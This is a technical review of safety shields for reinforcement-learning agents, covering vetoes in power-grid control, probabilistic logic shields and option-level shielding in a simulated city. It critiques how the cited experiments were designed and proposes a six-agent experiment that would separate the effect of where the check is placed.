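A high veto count can exaggerate the problem. If the policy proposes a forbidden disconnection and the shield does nothing instead, the grid may look almost the same five minutes later, and the policy may well propose the same action again. Ten vetoes can reflect a single misjudgement. Once a line is overloaded, the shield may also reject every proposal, good or bad, until the loading falls. A researcher could find out how many vetoes were necessary by running each blocked action in a copy of the simulation and checking whether the grid collapsed. The paper reports no such test, so its counts don't measure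 how conservative the shield is.

### Separating the hierarchy from the shield

An experiment needs all four combinations of policy and shield to tell the two effects apart. The paper reports all four only for a larger grid from a 2021 competition, which none of the policies had trained on. All four variants lasted the full 200 steps, so survival doesn't distinguish them. The table shows average peak loading, with vetoes per episode in brackets.

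| Policy | Without shield | With shield |
|---|---|---|
| Flat | 0.88 | 0.91 (18.8) |
| Hierarchical | 0.98 | 0.87 (12.4) |

The shield lowered the hierarchical policy's peak loading but not the flat policy's. The hierarchical policy had the highest peak without the shield, and adding the shield brought that peak only 0.01 below the unshielded flat policy's. These figures don't support the paper's claim that flat policies also break down on the large grid.

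Even this comparison may not isolate the effect of the shield. One passage describes the "CBF only" variant, shown here as the flat policy with a shield, as a learned policy with a veto, while others describe it as random or barely informed. If it was random, the difference between 0.88 and 0.91 reflects a change of policy as well as the added shield. A random shielded agent would also have survived every step on the large grid but only about half on the small one, which would suggest that the large-grid test was too easy.

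The paper doesn't say how many episodes this table covers, though its general rule is five. It also doesn't report how much results varied between episodes in any table. A separate run of what appears to be the full system on the same grid had the same peak loading but 10.0 vetoes instead of 12.4. In another transfer test, on a grid the paper doesn't name, the full system averaged 190 steps, a peak loading of 0.84 and 0.1 vetoes over 20 episodes.

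It is also unclear how the policy was transferred from the small grid to the large one. Using the actions listed in the appendix, the small grid has 21 actions and the large grid, with 59 lines, has 60. A network with 21 outputs cannot choose among 60 actions without some adaptation, and the paper describes none. The paper is a single-author preprint, and the manuscript still contains an instruction to replace its placeholder figures. Until someone repeats the experiments, its results are weak evidence for either the hierarchy or the shield.

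### Similar checks in other studies

De Jong, Viebahn and Shapovalova (2024) test a veto more cleanly in *Imitation Learning for Intra-Day Power Grid Operation through Topology Actions*. They trained five neural networks to imitate rule-based controllers on a 14-substation grid and ran the same networks with and without a check. The check simulates the neural network's action and replaces it with doing nothing if the predicted peak loading is both above 1 and higher than the current peak. Unlike the other veto, it allows an action that lowers an overloaded grid's peak loading from 1.2 to 1.05.

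The table shows the share of simulated days each controller completed. In the last column, an opponent disconnected a random line for four hours twice a day.

| Controller | No outages | Random outages |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 59.8% | 46.6% |
| Network alone | 96.3% | 86.3% |
| Network with veto | 99.0% | 89.6% |
| Network with veto, plus a search when overloaded | 99.9% | 93.8% |
| Search for the lowest loading at the next step | 99.7% | 81.8% |
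| Search that also simulates line failures | 100% | 92.4% |

The veto prevented almost three quarters of the network's failures without outages, but only about a quarter with random outages. A veto can stop the policy from causing harm, but when an outage has caused the problem, doing nothing often isn't enough. Once the loading passes 1, the fourth controller simulates every available action and chooses the best, which reduced the share of failed days under random outages from 10.4% to 6.2%. *Learning Topology Actions for Power Grid Control* (2025) describes another active fallback, in which the agent simulates actions in the order the network ranks them, executes the first that brings the peak below 90%, and does nothing only if none succeeds.

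The last two rows of the table show the value of keeping reserves. The controller that minimises the next step's loading failed on 18.2% of days with random outages, compared with 7.6% for the one that also simulates the loss of individual lines. The second controller took 4.7 seconds per decision instead of 0.7. De Jong and colleagues also reset the grid to its standard arrangement every day, which limits how much a series of permitted actions can weaken it.

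Dogoulis and Cordy tested a softer check on an agent whose decisions do resemble options. The agent acts only when the peak loading reaches a threshold. It makes one switching change, then does nothing until the loading reaches the threshold again. A learned model predicts the peak loading one step after each possible action. The program keeps the actions with the lowest predictions, multiplies the policy's probability for each by

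exp(−β × predicted peak ÷ τ),

and rescales the results. The constants β and τ set how strongly predicted risk counts. If β ÷ τ were 10, an action with a predicted peak of 0.9 would gain a factor of about seven over one with 1.1.

With this check, the agent survived all 2,017 steps on a 14-substation grid, compared with 1,679 for a similar policy without it. On a 36-substation grid, survival rose from 1,391 to 1,774 steps, and on the largest grid from 113 to 435. Each figure is an average over only five test episodes. The agent also trained with the check, so the gains may come partly from better training. The prediction covers a single step, although a decision can last for hours. The agent can still respond to later problems because its waiting period ends as soon as the loading reaches the threshold.

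## Comparing the two placements in simulated city navigation

Unlike the studies described so far, Ascari and colleagues compared the two kinds of check on the same task. Their method, Probabilistic Option Shielding, learns how likely each option is to finish without a violation and makes the agent choose risky options less often. They compared it with a shield that treats single actions in the same way. On one of their two maps, the option-level check led to far fewer violations. But the two shields also estimate risk over different time horizons, and an agent with options finds the goal more easily, so the result does not measure the effect of placement alone.

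### Scoring single actions with a logic program

The primitive-level shield comes from *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields* (Yang, Marra and colleagues, 2023). It uses a probabilistic logic program, which is a set of facts with probabilities attached and rules for drawing conclusions from them. In the paper's example, a car's sensors put the probability of an obstacle in front at 0.8. Under one rule, accelerating towards an obstacle causes a crash with probability 0.9, so accelerating is safe with probability 1 − 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.28.

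The shield reweights the policy by each action's chance of being safe. The table completes the example, assuming that turning towards an obstacle always causes a crash and that braking or doing nothing never does.

| Action | Policy's probability | Chance of being safe | Probability after reweighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.19 |
| Accelerate | 0.50 | 0.28 | 0.27 |
| Brake | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.19 |
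| Turn left | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.15 |
| Turn right | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.19 |

The chance that the car's next action is safe rises from 52% to 68%, although accelerating is still the most likely choice. Yang and colleagues prove that reweighting never makes a policy less safe by the program's scores. This is because the new chance of safety is the average of the squared scores divided by the average score, and an average of squares is never smaller than the square of the average.

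This shield needs only rules about what is dangerous, not a full model of the environment. The learning algorithm can also adjust the policy through the shield's calculation. Because the shield's program scores every available action, the policy can learn about dangerous actions without trying them, which a mask does not allow.

### From one step to a whole option

Ascari and colleagues point out that a step can be safe and still lead to trouble. A car that accelerates towards a green light does nothing wrong at that moment, but may be unable to stop when the light turns red. They therefore score an option by everything that happens until it ends. If the option starts in state s₀ and lasts T steps, its safety is

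P(safe | s₀, o) = E[ P(safe | s₀, a₀) × P(safe | s₁, a₁) × … × P(safe | s_T₋₁, a_T₋₁) ].

The logic program supplies each factor, and E is the average over all the ways the option might unfold. The shield then reweights the options by these scores, as the other shield reweights actions.

Small risks compound in this product. An option with 50 steps, each safe with probability 0.99, scores 0.99^50, or about 0.61. A check that looks at one step at a time would score each step 0.99 and would be unlikely to intervene.

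Multiplying the step scores is correct only if the steps' risks are independent once the path is known. Suppose an option covers ten cells of a street, and the only doubt is whether the whole street is closed (probability 0.1). The program scores each step at 0.9, so the product is about 0.35, but the true chance of a safe trip is 0.9. Uncertainty about one fact that holds for the whole trip therefore makes long options look much more dangerous than they are. This problem did not arise in the experiments because the researchers assumed correct rules and noise-free sensors, so every step scores exactly 0 or 1, and an option's score is the probability that none of its steps is a violation.

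Computing the average directly would require a list of every possible path. A recursive equation avoids this:

P(safe | s, o) = E[ P(safe | s, a) × ( β(s′) + (1 − β(s′)) × P(safe | s′, o) ) ],

where a is the option's next action, s′ is the state that follows and β(s′) is the probability that the option ends there. If the option ends, nothing more can go wrong with it, so the bracket equals 1. If it continues, the rest of its run contributes its own score.

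A program can solve this equation by starting with any guess and applying the right-hand side repeatedly. For example, an option passes through cells A, B and C and ends when it leaves C. Its steps have scores of 1, 0.9 and 0.8.

| Round | Score from A | Score from B | Score from C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial guess | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.45 | 0.72 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.80 |

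After three rounds the scores are correct and stop changing. Ascari and colleagues prove that this always happens within N rounds if the option never lasts longer than N steps. After k rounds, the scores from any two initial guesses differ by at most the original difference times the probability that the option is still running after k steps. That probability is zero after N steps, so every guess leads to the same scores, which are the only solution.

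The limit on duration matters because, for an option that circles a block safely forever, the equation reduces to "score = score", which any number solves.

### Learning the scores from experience

The equation still contains an average over next states, which requires a model of the environment. Ascari and colleagues replace that average with experience. A component called a safety critic stores an estimate for each state and option. After every step of a running option, the program calculates a target,

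y = P(safe | s, a) × ( β(s′) + (1 − β(s′)) × current estimate for s′ and o ),

and moves the estimate for s part of the way towards it. If the estimate for cell C is 0.5, the target is 0.8 and the step size is 0.1, the new estimate is 0.53. Over many visits, information about a dangerous cell travels backwards along the option's path to the place where the agent chooses the option.

In the main experiments, the critic is a small neural network that takes the agent's row, its column and whether it is school time, and outputs a score for each of the four options. The researchers tested both a pretrained critic, which is trained before the agent starts learning its task, and an online critic, which is trained alongside the agent.

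Options simplify this kind of learning because an option's score depends on its internal policy and the environment, not on which option the agent would choose next. The critic can therefore learn from data that any agent collected with the same options. The long-term risk of a single action, however, depends on what the agent does afterwards.

The critic takes coordinates as input, so what it learns applies to only one map. If a pedestrian crossing moved by five cells, the critic's estimates would be wrong until it had learned the new position. The logic program refers only to neighbouring cells, so it would work in any city with the same rules.

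### Two maps and four options

The experiments use a simulator from *LogiCity* (2024), a grid city in which logical rules control cars, ambulances and pedestrians. In the simulator's own navigation task, the agent receives a path and chooses only whether to stop or move at slow, normal or fast speed. Other road users react to the agent, and the mix of road users changes between training and testing. Ascari and colleagues built a simpler task in which the agent has to find its own way from a fixed start to a fixed goal by moving left, right, up or down, or stopping.

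Each episode has a 50% chance of taking place at school time, when pedestrians occupy the shortest route. The agent earns 1 point for reaching the goal and nothing otherwise. An episode ends when the agent reaches the goal, commits a safety violation or reaches the step limit.

| | Large Map | Stochastic Map |
|---|---|---|
| Grid | 43 × 43 | 23 × 23 |
| Start and goal (row, column) | (30, 32) and (0, 42) | (20, 12) and (0, 12) |
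| Step limit | 800 | 250 |
| Pedestrians at school time | 8 | 3 |
| Always forbidden | a military zone | nothing |
| Chance that a move repeats | none | 0.3 |

On the Large Map, the military zone lies between the start and the goal and extends from column 14 to the right-hand edge, so the agent has to go around its left end. This takes at least 78 moves (19 left, 30 up and 29 right), compared with 40 without the zone.

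The Stochastic Map adds a form of inertia. At each step, the agent has a 0.3 chance of repeating its previous move instead of making the one it has chosen, so it may keep moving when it tries to stop.

The designer supplied four options in advance, one for each direction. Each option takes the agent to the next intersection in that direction and ends there, or ends immediately if there is none.

All the agents learn with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used algorithm that improves a policy in small steps. Ascari and colleagues compared their method with five others:

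- single actions without a shield;
- single actions with the one-step logic shield;
- options without any safety mechanism;
- options with a penalty in the reward for each violation;
- options with a limit on violations, which training enforces through a penalty that adjusts itself (the Lagrangian method).

They ran each method ten times with different random seeds, for 500,000 steps each time, and counted all the violations during training.

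### Results on the two maps

On the Stochastic Map, every method found a nearly optimal route. The table shows how many fewer violations the option-level shield had than three of the other methods.

| Compared with | Pretrained critic | Online critic |
|---|---|---|
| Single actions with the one-step shield | 98% fewer | 75% fewer |
| Options with a penalty | 99% fewer | 79% fewer |
| Options with a limit on violations | 99% fewer | 80% fewer |

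These percentages also imply that the one-step shield was not very effective here. Agents using it had only about a fifth fewer violations than the option agents that relied on penalties or limits.

In Ascari and colleagues' tuning runs, option agents with a limit on violations averaged 77 violations. If the main runs were similar, the online critic allowed about 15, the one-step shield about 60 and the pretrained critic about one. An efficient trip takes around 30 steps, so 500,000 steps contain roughly 16,000 episodes, and even 60 violations would affect fewer than 1% of them. The comparison therefore mostly concerns mistakes during learning. The researchers report no separate violation rate for the finished policies, so the experiment doesn't show which shield would be safer in deployment.

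On the Large Map, the agents with single actions never learned to reach the goal, with or without a shield. They had few violations, but they also had little opportunity to enter the military zone because they never got far, so the two placements can't be compared on this map. Among the agents with options, the online critic reduced violations by 87% compared with no safety mechanism and by 83% compared with a limit on violations. Agents with the pretrained critic had almost no violations.

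The option-level shield was also fast, because it computes a new score only when the agent chooses a new option. On the Large Map, 100,000 steps took 104 seconds with a pretrained critic and 156 with an online one, compared with 182 for the one-step shield. On the smaller map, the version with the online critic was the slowest of the three, at 193 seconds.

### A short view against a long one

The one-step shield reads noise-free sensors for the four adjacent cells, so it gives probability zero to any move into an occupied cell. If the pedestrians stay in their cells during an episode, as the task description suggests, a single-action agent can hit one only when inertia repeats an earlier move. In that case, all the violations behind the 98% and 75% figures would come from repeated moves, a danger the shield cannot detect because its program has no rule about them.

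Suppose the agent has just moved up a road with a pedestrian ahead. The table compares the shield's scores with the agent's true chances of staying safe if it tries to stop as soon as it can. For "up", this means stopping after that one move.

| Moves needed to reach the pedestrian's cell | Shield's score for "stop" | True safety of "stop" | Shield's score for "up" | True safety of "up", then stopping |
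|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.70 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.91 | 1 | 0.70 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.97 | 1 | 0.91 |

When the agent is two moves from the pedestrian, the shield permits another step up because the next cell is empty. Once the agent is next to the pedestrian, even "stop" carries a 0.3 chance of a collision. A shield that looked two steps ahead and accounted for inertia could discourage the first step without using options.

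Yang and colleagues had already found that looking further ahead helps a shield on single actions when they extended their own shield from one step to several in a version of Pac-Man.

| Steps ahead | Return | Violations (normalised) | Size of the compiled program | Time to evaluate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.81 | 0.82 | 116 | 0.01 s |
| 2 | 0.85 | 0.65 | 1,073 | 0.08 s |
| 3 | 0.86 | 0.57 | 8,246 | 0.66 s |
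| 4 | not tested | not tested | 373,676 | 27.39 s |

Going from one step to three reduced violations by 30% and slightly raised the return. The computation grew so quickly that no agent was trained with four steps. In the car-racing test, the sensors reported nearby grass but not the car's speed, so the shield ignored momentum. Agents with a shield that rejected actions outright had 18% more violations than agents with no shield.

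Options may still have an advantage beyond a longer view, because each one commits the agent to a whole road, which makes a dangerous choice easier to recognise. At an intersection below the pedestrians, the option "up" runs straight into them, so its score is 0 even if no move ever repeats, and reweighting removes it. Ascari and colleagues show this in their maps of the critic's scores, where going up from the centre is unsafe at school time and going left is safe from everywhere. With single actions, "up" is only moderately risky until the last moment, because the agent can still stop. From two moves away, the true scores are 0.70 for "up" and 0.91 for "stop", and reweighting an even split between them still leaves "up" with a probability of 0.43. A single-action shield with the same foresight could get a similar effect from a strict threshold, such as blocking every action that scores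 below 0.9.

### Learned long-term risk for single actions

A long view of single actions need not come from a logic program that grows exponentially. Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to be Safe*, train a critic to estimate the chance that an action will lead to failure later on. Their estimate is

Q(s, a) = I(s) + (1 − I(s)) × γ × E[ Q(s′, a′) ],

where I(s) is 1 if state s is a failure and 0 otherwise, a′ is the policy's next action, and γ makes distant failures count for less. The policy may choose only actions with an estimate at or below a threshold ε. They tested this on simulated navigation, a four-legged robot and a robotic hand, and had substantially fewer failures on new tasks than with earlier methods.

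The critic's estimate of how dangerous an action is depends on what the agent does afterwards. If the training data include a random policy from early in learning, even a cautious action looks dangerous, because reckless ones followed it. Srinivasan and colleagues therefore train the critic on runs in which it was already restricting the policy. Ascari and colleagues note that this method treats every unsafe event as the end of an episode, whereas a real car can bump into another and drive on. They don't include the method in their experiment.

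A more recent candidate is the method that Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli (2025), in *PROSH*, developed for single actions without a model of the environment. The agent carries a risk budget, which is the expected cost it may still incur. When a proposed policy would exceed the budget, the shield mixes it with the action that a learned critic considers safest. Suppose the budget is 0.1, the proposed policy has an expected cost of 0.3 and the safest action has one of 0.02, without discounting. The shield then takes the safest action with probability

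(0.3 − 0.1) ÷ (0.3 − 0.02) = 0.71,

which brings the expected cost to exactly 0.1. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove a limit on the expected cost during training that depends on how accurate the critic is. Either method could give a single-action agent on the Stochastic Map the foresight that it lacked.

### Options also make the goal easier to find

An agent that gets no reward until it reaches the goal has to reach it by chance at least once. Longer moves make this much more likely. According to *Q-Shaped Options for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2026), options reduce the effective decision horizon, the number of choices between the start and the goal.

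The researchers collected four times as many single actions as options per update to make the amounts of experience comparable, which suggests that an option lasts about four steps on average. On an open grid, a walker that picks a random direction at every step is typically about 28 cells from its start after 800 steps, while one that keeps each direction for four steps is about 57 cells away. The best route on the Large Map takes at least 78 moves and starts by leading away from the goal, so this difference could decide whether an agent ever finds it. The single-action agents failed on that map with and without a shield, which fits this explanation and isn't evidence against checking single actions.

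In the tuning runs on the Large Map, option agents also failed to learn to reach the goal when they were penalized for violations, at every penalty the researchers tried between 0.1 and 1 point per violation. Agents with the same options but no penalty did learn to reach it. The penalized agents probably failed because violations are common early in training and reaching the goal is rare, so they learned to avoid danger before they had found the goal. The shield changes the agent's choices without reducing its reward, which may be why it avoided this problem.

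### Violations during pretraining

The figure of 98% leaves out the violations that must have occurred while the critic was being pretrained. With noise-free sensors, a step scores 0 only if it enters a forbidden cell. The critic learns from steps that an agent has taken, so it can learn that an option is unsafe only after some agent has run into a pedestrian or entered the military zone. The near-zero totals for the pretrained critic cannot include those events. Ascari and colleagues do not report how many there were or how much data the critic received.

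Leaving out failures during pretraining is reasonable if they do no harm. Srinivasan and colleagues divide learning into two phases and count only failures in the second as real. In the first, the agent is allowed to fail because, for example, it is in a simulation, moves slowly or has a person watching. There would be no such first phase for a city without an accurate simulator.

The online critic is therefore the fairer comparison with the one-step shield, which needs no pretraining. The online critic's 75% reduction counts every violation from the start of training. Until the critic has been trained on some violations, its estimates contain little information and its shield can do little to prevent them.

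The critic could learn with fewer violations. The logic program can score the next move before the agent makes it, so if the score is 0, the program could end the option before that move and still record the 0 for the critic. The experiment does not test this combination of a primitive-level check and an option-level one.

### When an unsafe option remains likely

Reweighting makes an unsafe option less likely but excludes it only if its score is exactly 0. Suppose the policy gives an option a probability of 0.99 and the critic gives it a score of 0.05. The only alternative has a probability of 0.01 and a score of 1. After reweighting, the unsafe option still has a probability of

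0.99 × 0.05 ÷ (0.99 × 0.05 + 0.01 × 1) = 0.83.

The policy became safer, as the proof implies, but only from 6% to 21%. A policy's strong preference for a dangerous option can outweigh the shield. A threshold like the one used in Snake would have blocked the option.

The method also has no fallback. Shperberg, Liu and Stone (2022), in *Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects*, switch to a default policy when their shield classifies every action as unsafe. The option-level shield always selects an option, because the neural critic never outputs exactly 0. If the policy gives four options equal probability and the critic scores them 0.0001, 0.000001, 0.000001 and 0.000001, the shield will almost certainly select the first, although a violation is nearly certain with any of them.

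### The blind spot at the end of an option

Unlike the water tank's option-level winning region, this score sets no condition on where the option ends, so an option that leaves the agent in a trap can have a perfect score.

In an invented example on a map with the same inertia, the agent reaches a junction where it can choose "Up" or "Left". "Up" follows an empty road to a crossing directly below a pedestrian. Every step on the way is safe, so its score is 1. But the agent's last move before the crossing is up, so whatever option it chooses next, it has a 0.3 chance of moving up once more and hitting the pedestrian. "Left" has a 0.05 chance of a violation on the way and ends at a harmless crossing.

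| Option | Score | Best chance of safety after it ends | Chance of getting through both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Left | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.95 |

The shield rates "up" slightly higher, although "up" is six times as likely to end in a collision. When the agent reaches the crossing, the critic may correctly give every option a low score, but the agent has already made the mistake. Shperberg and colleagues describe the general pattern as a chain of states in which every action leads to the next state and the last state is a catastrophe. The action to avoid is the one that enters the chain, even if the harm comes many steps later. If an option ends at the entrance to such a chain, its score does not include the catastrophe.

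One possible fix is to change the recursive equation so that, where an option ends, it uses the score of the safest option available there instead of 1. "Up" would then have a score of 0.70. However, the score would extend over option after option, possibly without end. As with the Snake shield's horizon, the designer would have to limit the number of options the score covers or give later ones less weight. The score would also be optimistic, since the agent might not choose the safest option next.

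The pretrained critic's near-zero violations suggest that neither map contains many such traps on the routes the agents used. The reward may also help agents avoid these traps, because agents that repeatedly fail at a crossing receive less reward for going there. But they learn this only by failing, and a shield is meant to prevent those failures.

### Errors in the critic's estimates

On the Stochastic Map, the agent's risk depends partly on its previous move, which the critic doesn't receive as an input. In the invented example above, suppose the agent is at the crossing below the pedestrian and the program scores the moves the agent actually makes. The option "left" is safe with probability 0.70 if the agent arrived from below, and with probability 1 if it arrived from the side. If half of the training data came from each direction, the critic learns 0.85 for both. An agent that later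 always arrives from below would then face a risk of 0.30, twice the critic's estimate of 0.15. The score therefore depends on the policy that collected the data, which the theory rules out by assuming that the state contains everything relevant.

Rarely visited states pose a different problem, since the network has to extrapolate from other states. *Safe Autonomous Racing via Approximate Reachability on Ego-vision* (2021) compares learned safety critics with the true set of safe states in a simple system. One type of critic is designed to underestimate safety, but it is guaranteed to do so only on average and may still overestimate the safety of a particular state. A second type correctly identified most of the safe states, but its accuracy depended heavily on the choice of threshold.

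When an online critic overrates a dangerous option, the agent tries it and the resulting violation corrects the estimate, but an underrated safe option can stay underrated because the agent rarely chooses it. In the tabular alternative to the network version, the online critic on the Stochastic Map uses a step size of 1, so each new target replaces the old estimate. A single unlucky slide on an option's first step could then make the shield more conservative by setting the option's score to 0, after which the agent would never choose it from that cell again.

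The theorem about a unique solution applies to the exact scores, so it does not cover any of these errors. The researchers checked the learned scores mainly by inspecting maps of them.

### An experiment that would isolate placement

To separate the effect of placement from the effects of foresight and exploration, an experiment would need agents that differ in one respect at a time. The following six would be enough to start with.

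| Agent | Chooses among | What the check judges | When it checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | options | no check | never |
| B | options | the rest of the option | once, at the start |
| C | options | the rest of the option | at every step, and may interrupt |
| D | options | the next move only | at every step, and may interrupt |
| E | single actions | the next move only | at every step |
| F | single actions | long-term risk of the action | at every step |

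Agent B uses the existing option-level shield, and agent E uses the one-step shield. Agent C would be easy to add, because the critic already estimates how safe it is to continue an option from every state along its path. Agent F could use the critic of Srinivasan and colleagues or the risk budget of Hamel-De le Court and colleagues.

B and C have the same options and the same critic, so comparing them would show whether it matters that the check runs only once. C and D would differ only in foresight, and D and E mainly in what the agent chooses among. If F had as few violations as B on the Stochastic Map, foresight would be enough to explain the published advantage. If B still did better than F with equally accurate scores, options would have a separate benefit, perhaps because they turn a gradual danger into one clear decision.

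Several conditions would have to be equal for all six agents. Each learned critic should receive the previous move as an input and the same amount of training data. The totals should include violations during pretraining. The one-step program should have a rule for repeated moves. All the shields should use their scores the same way, either by reweighting or with a threshold. The researchers would also have to choose a map on which single actions can reach the goal, or let every agent choose from both macro-actions and single actions. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (2025), an overview of learning with options, describes policies that choose from both options and single actions, so such an agent would not be unusual.

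The test should also include events that nobody can foresee when an option starts. In the published task, school time never changes during an episode, and the description includes no pedestrian who steps out halfway along a road. An option that is safe when it begins therefore stays safe, apart from inertia, so checking only once adds little risk. On a map where a pedestrian sometimes enters the road two cells ahead of the agent, B could not react until the next intersection, whereas C, D, E and F could respond at the next step if their sensors and critics covered the new pedestrian.
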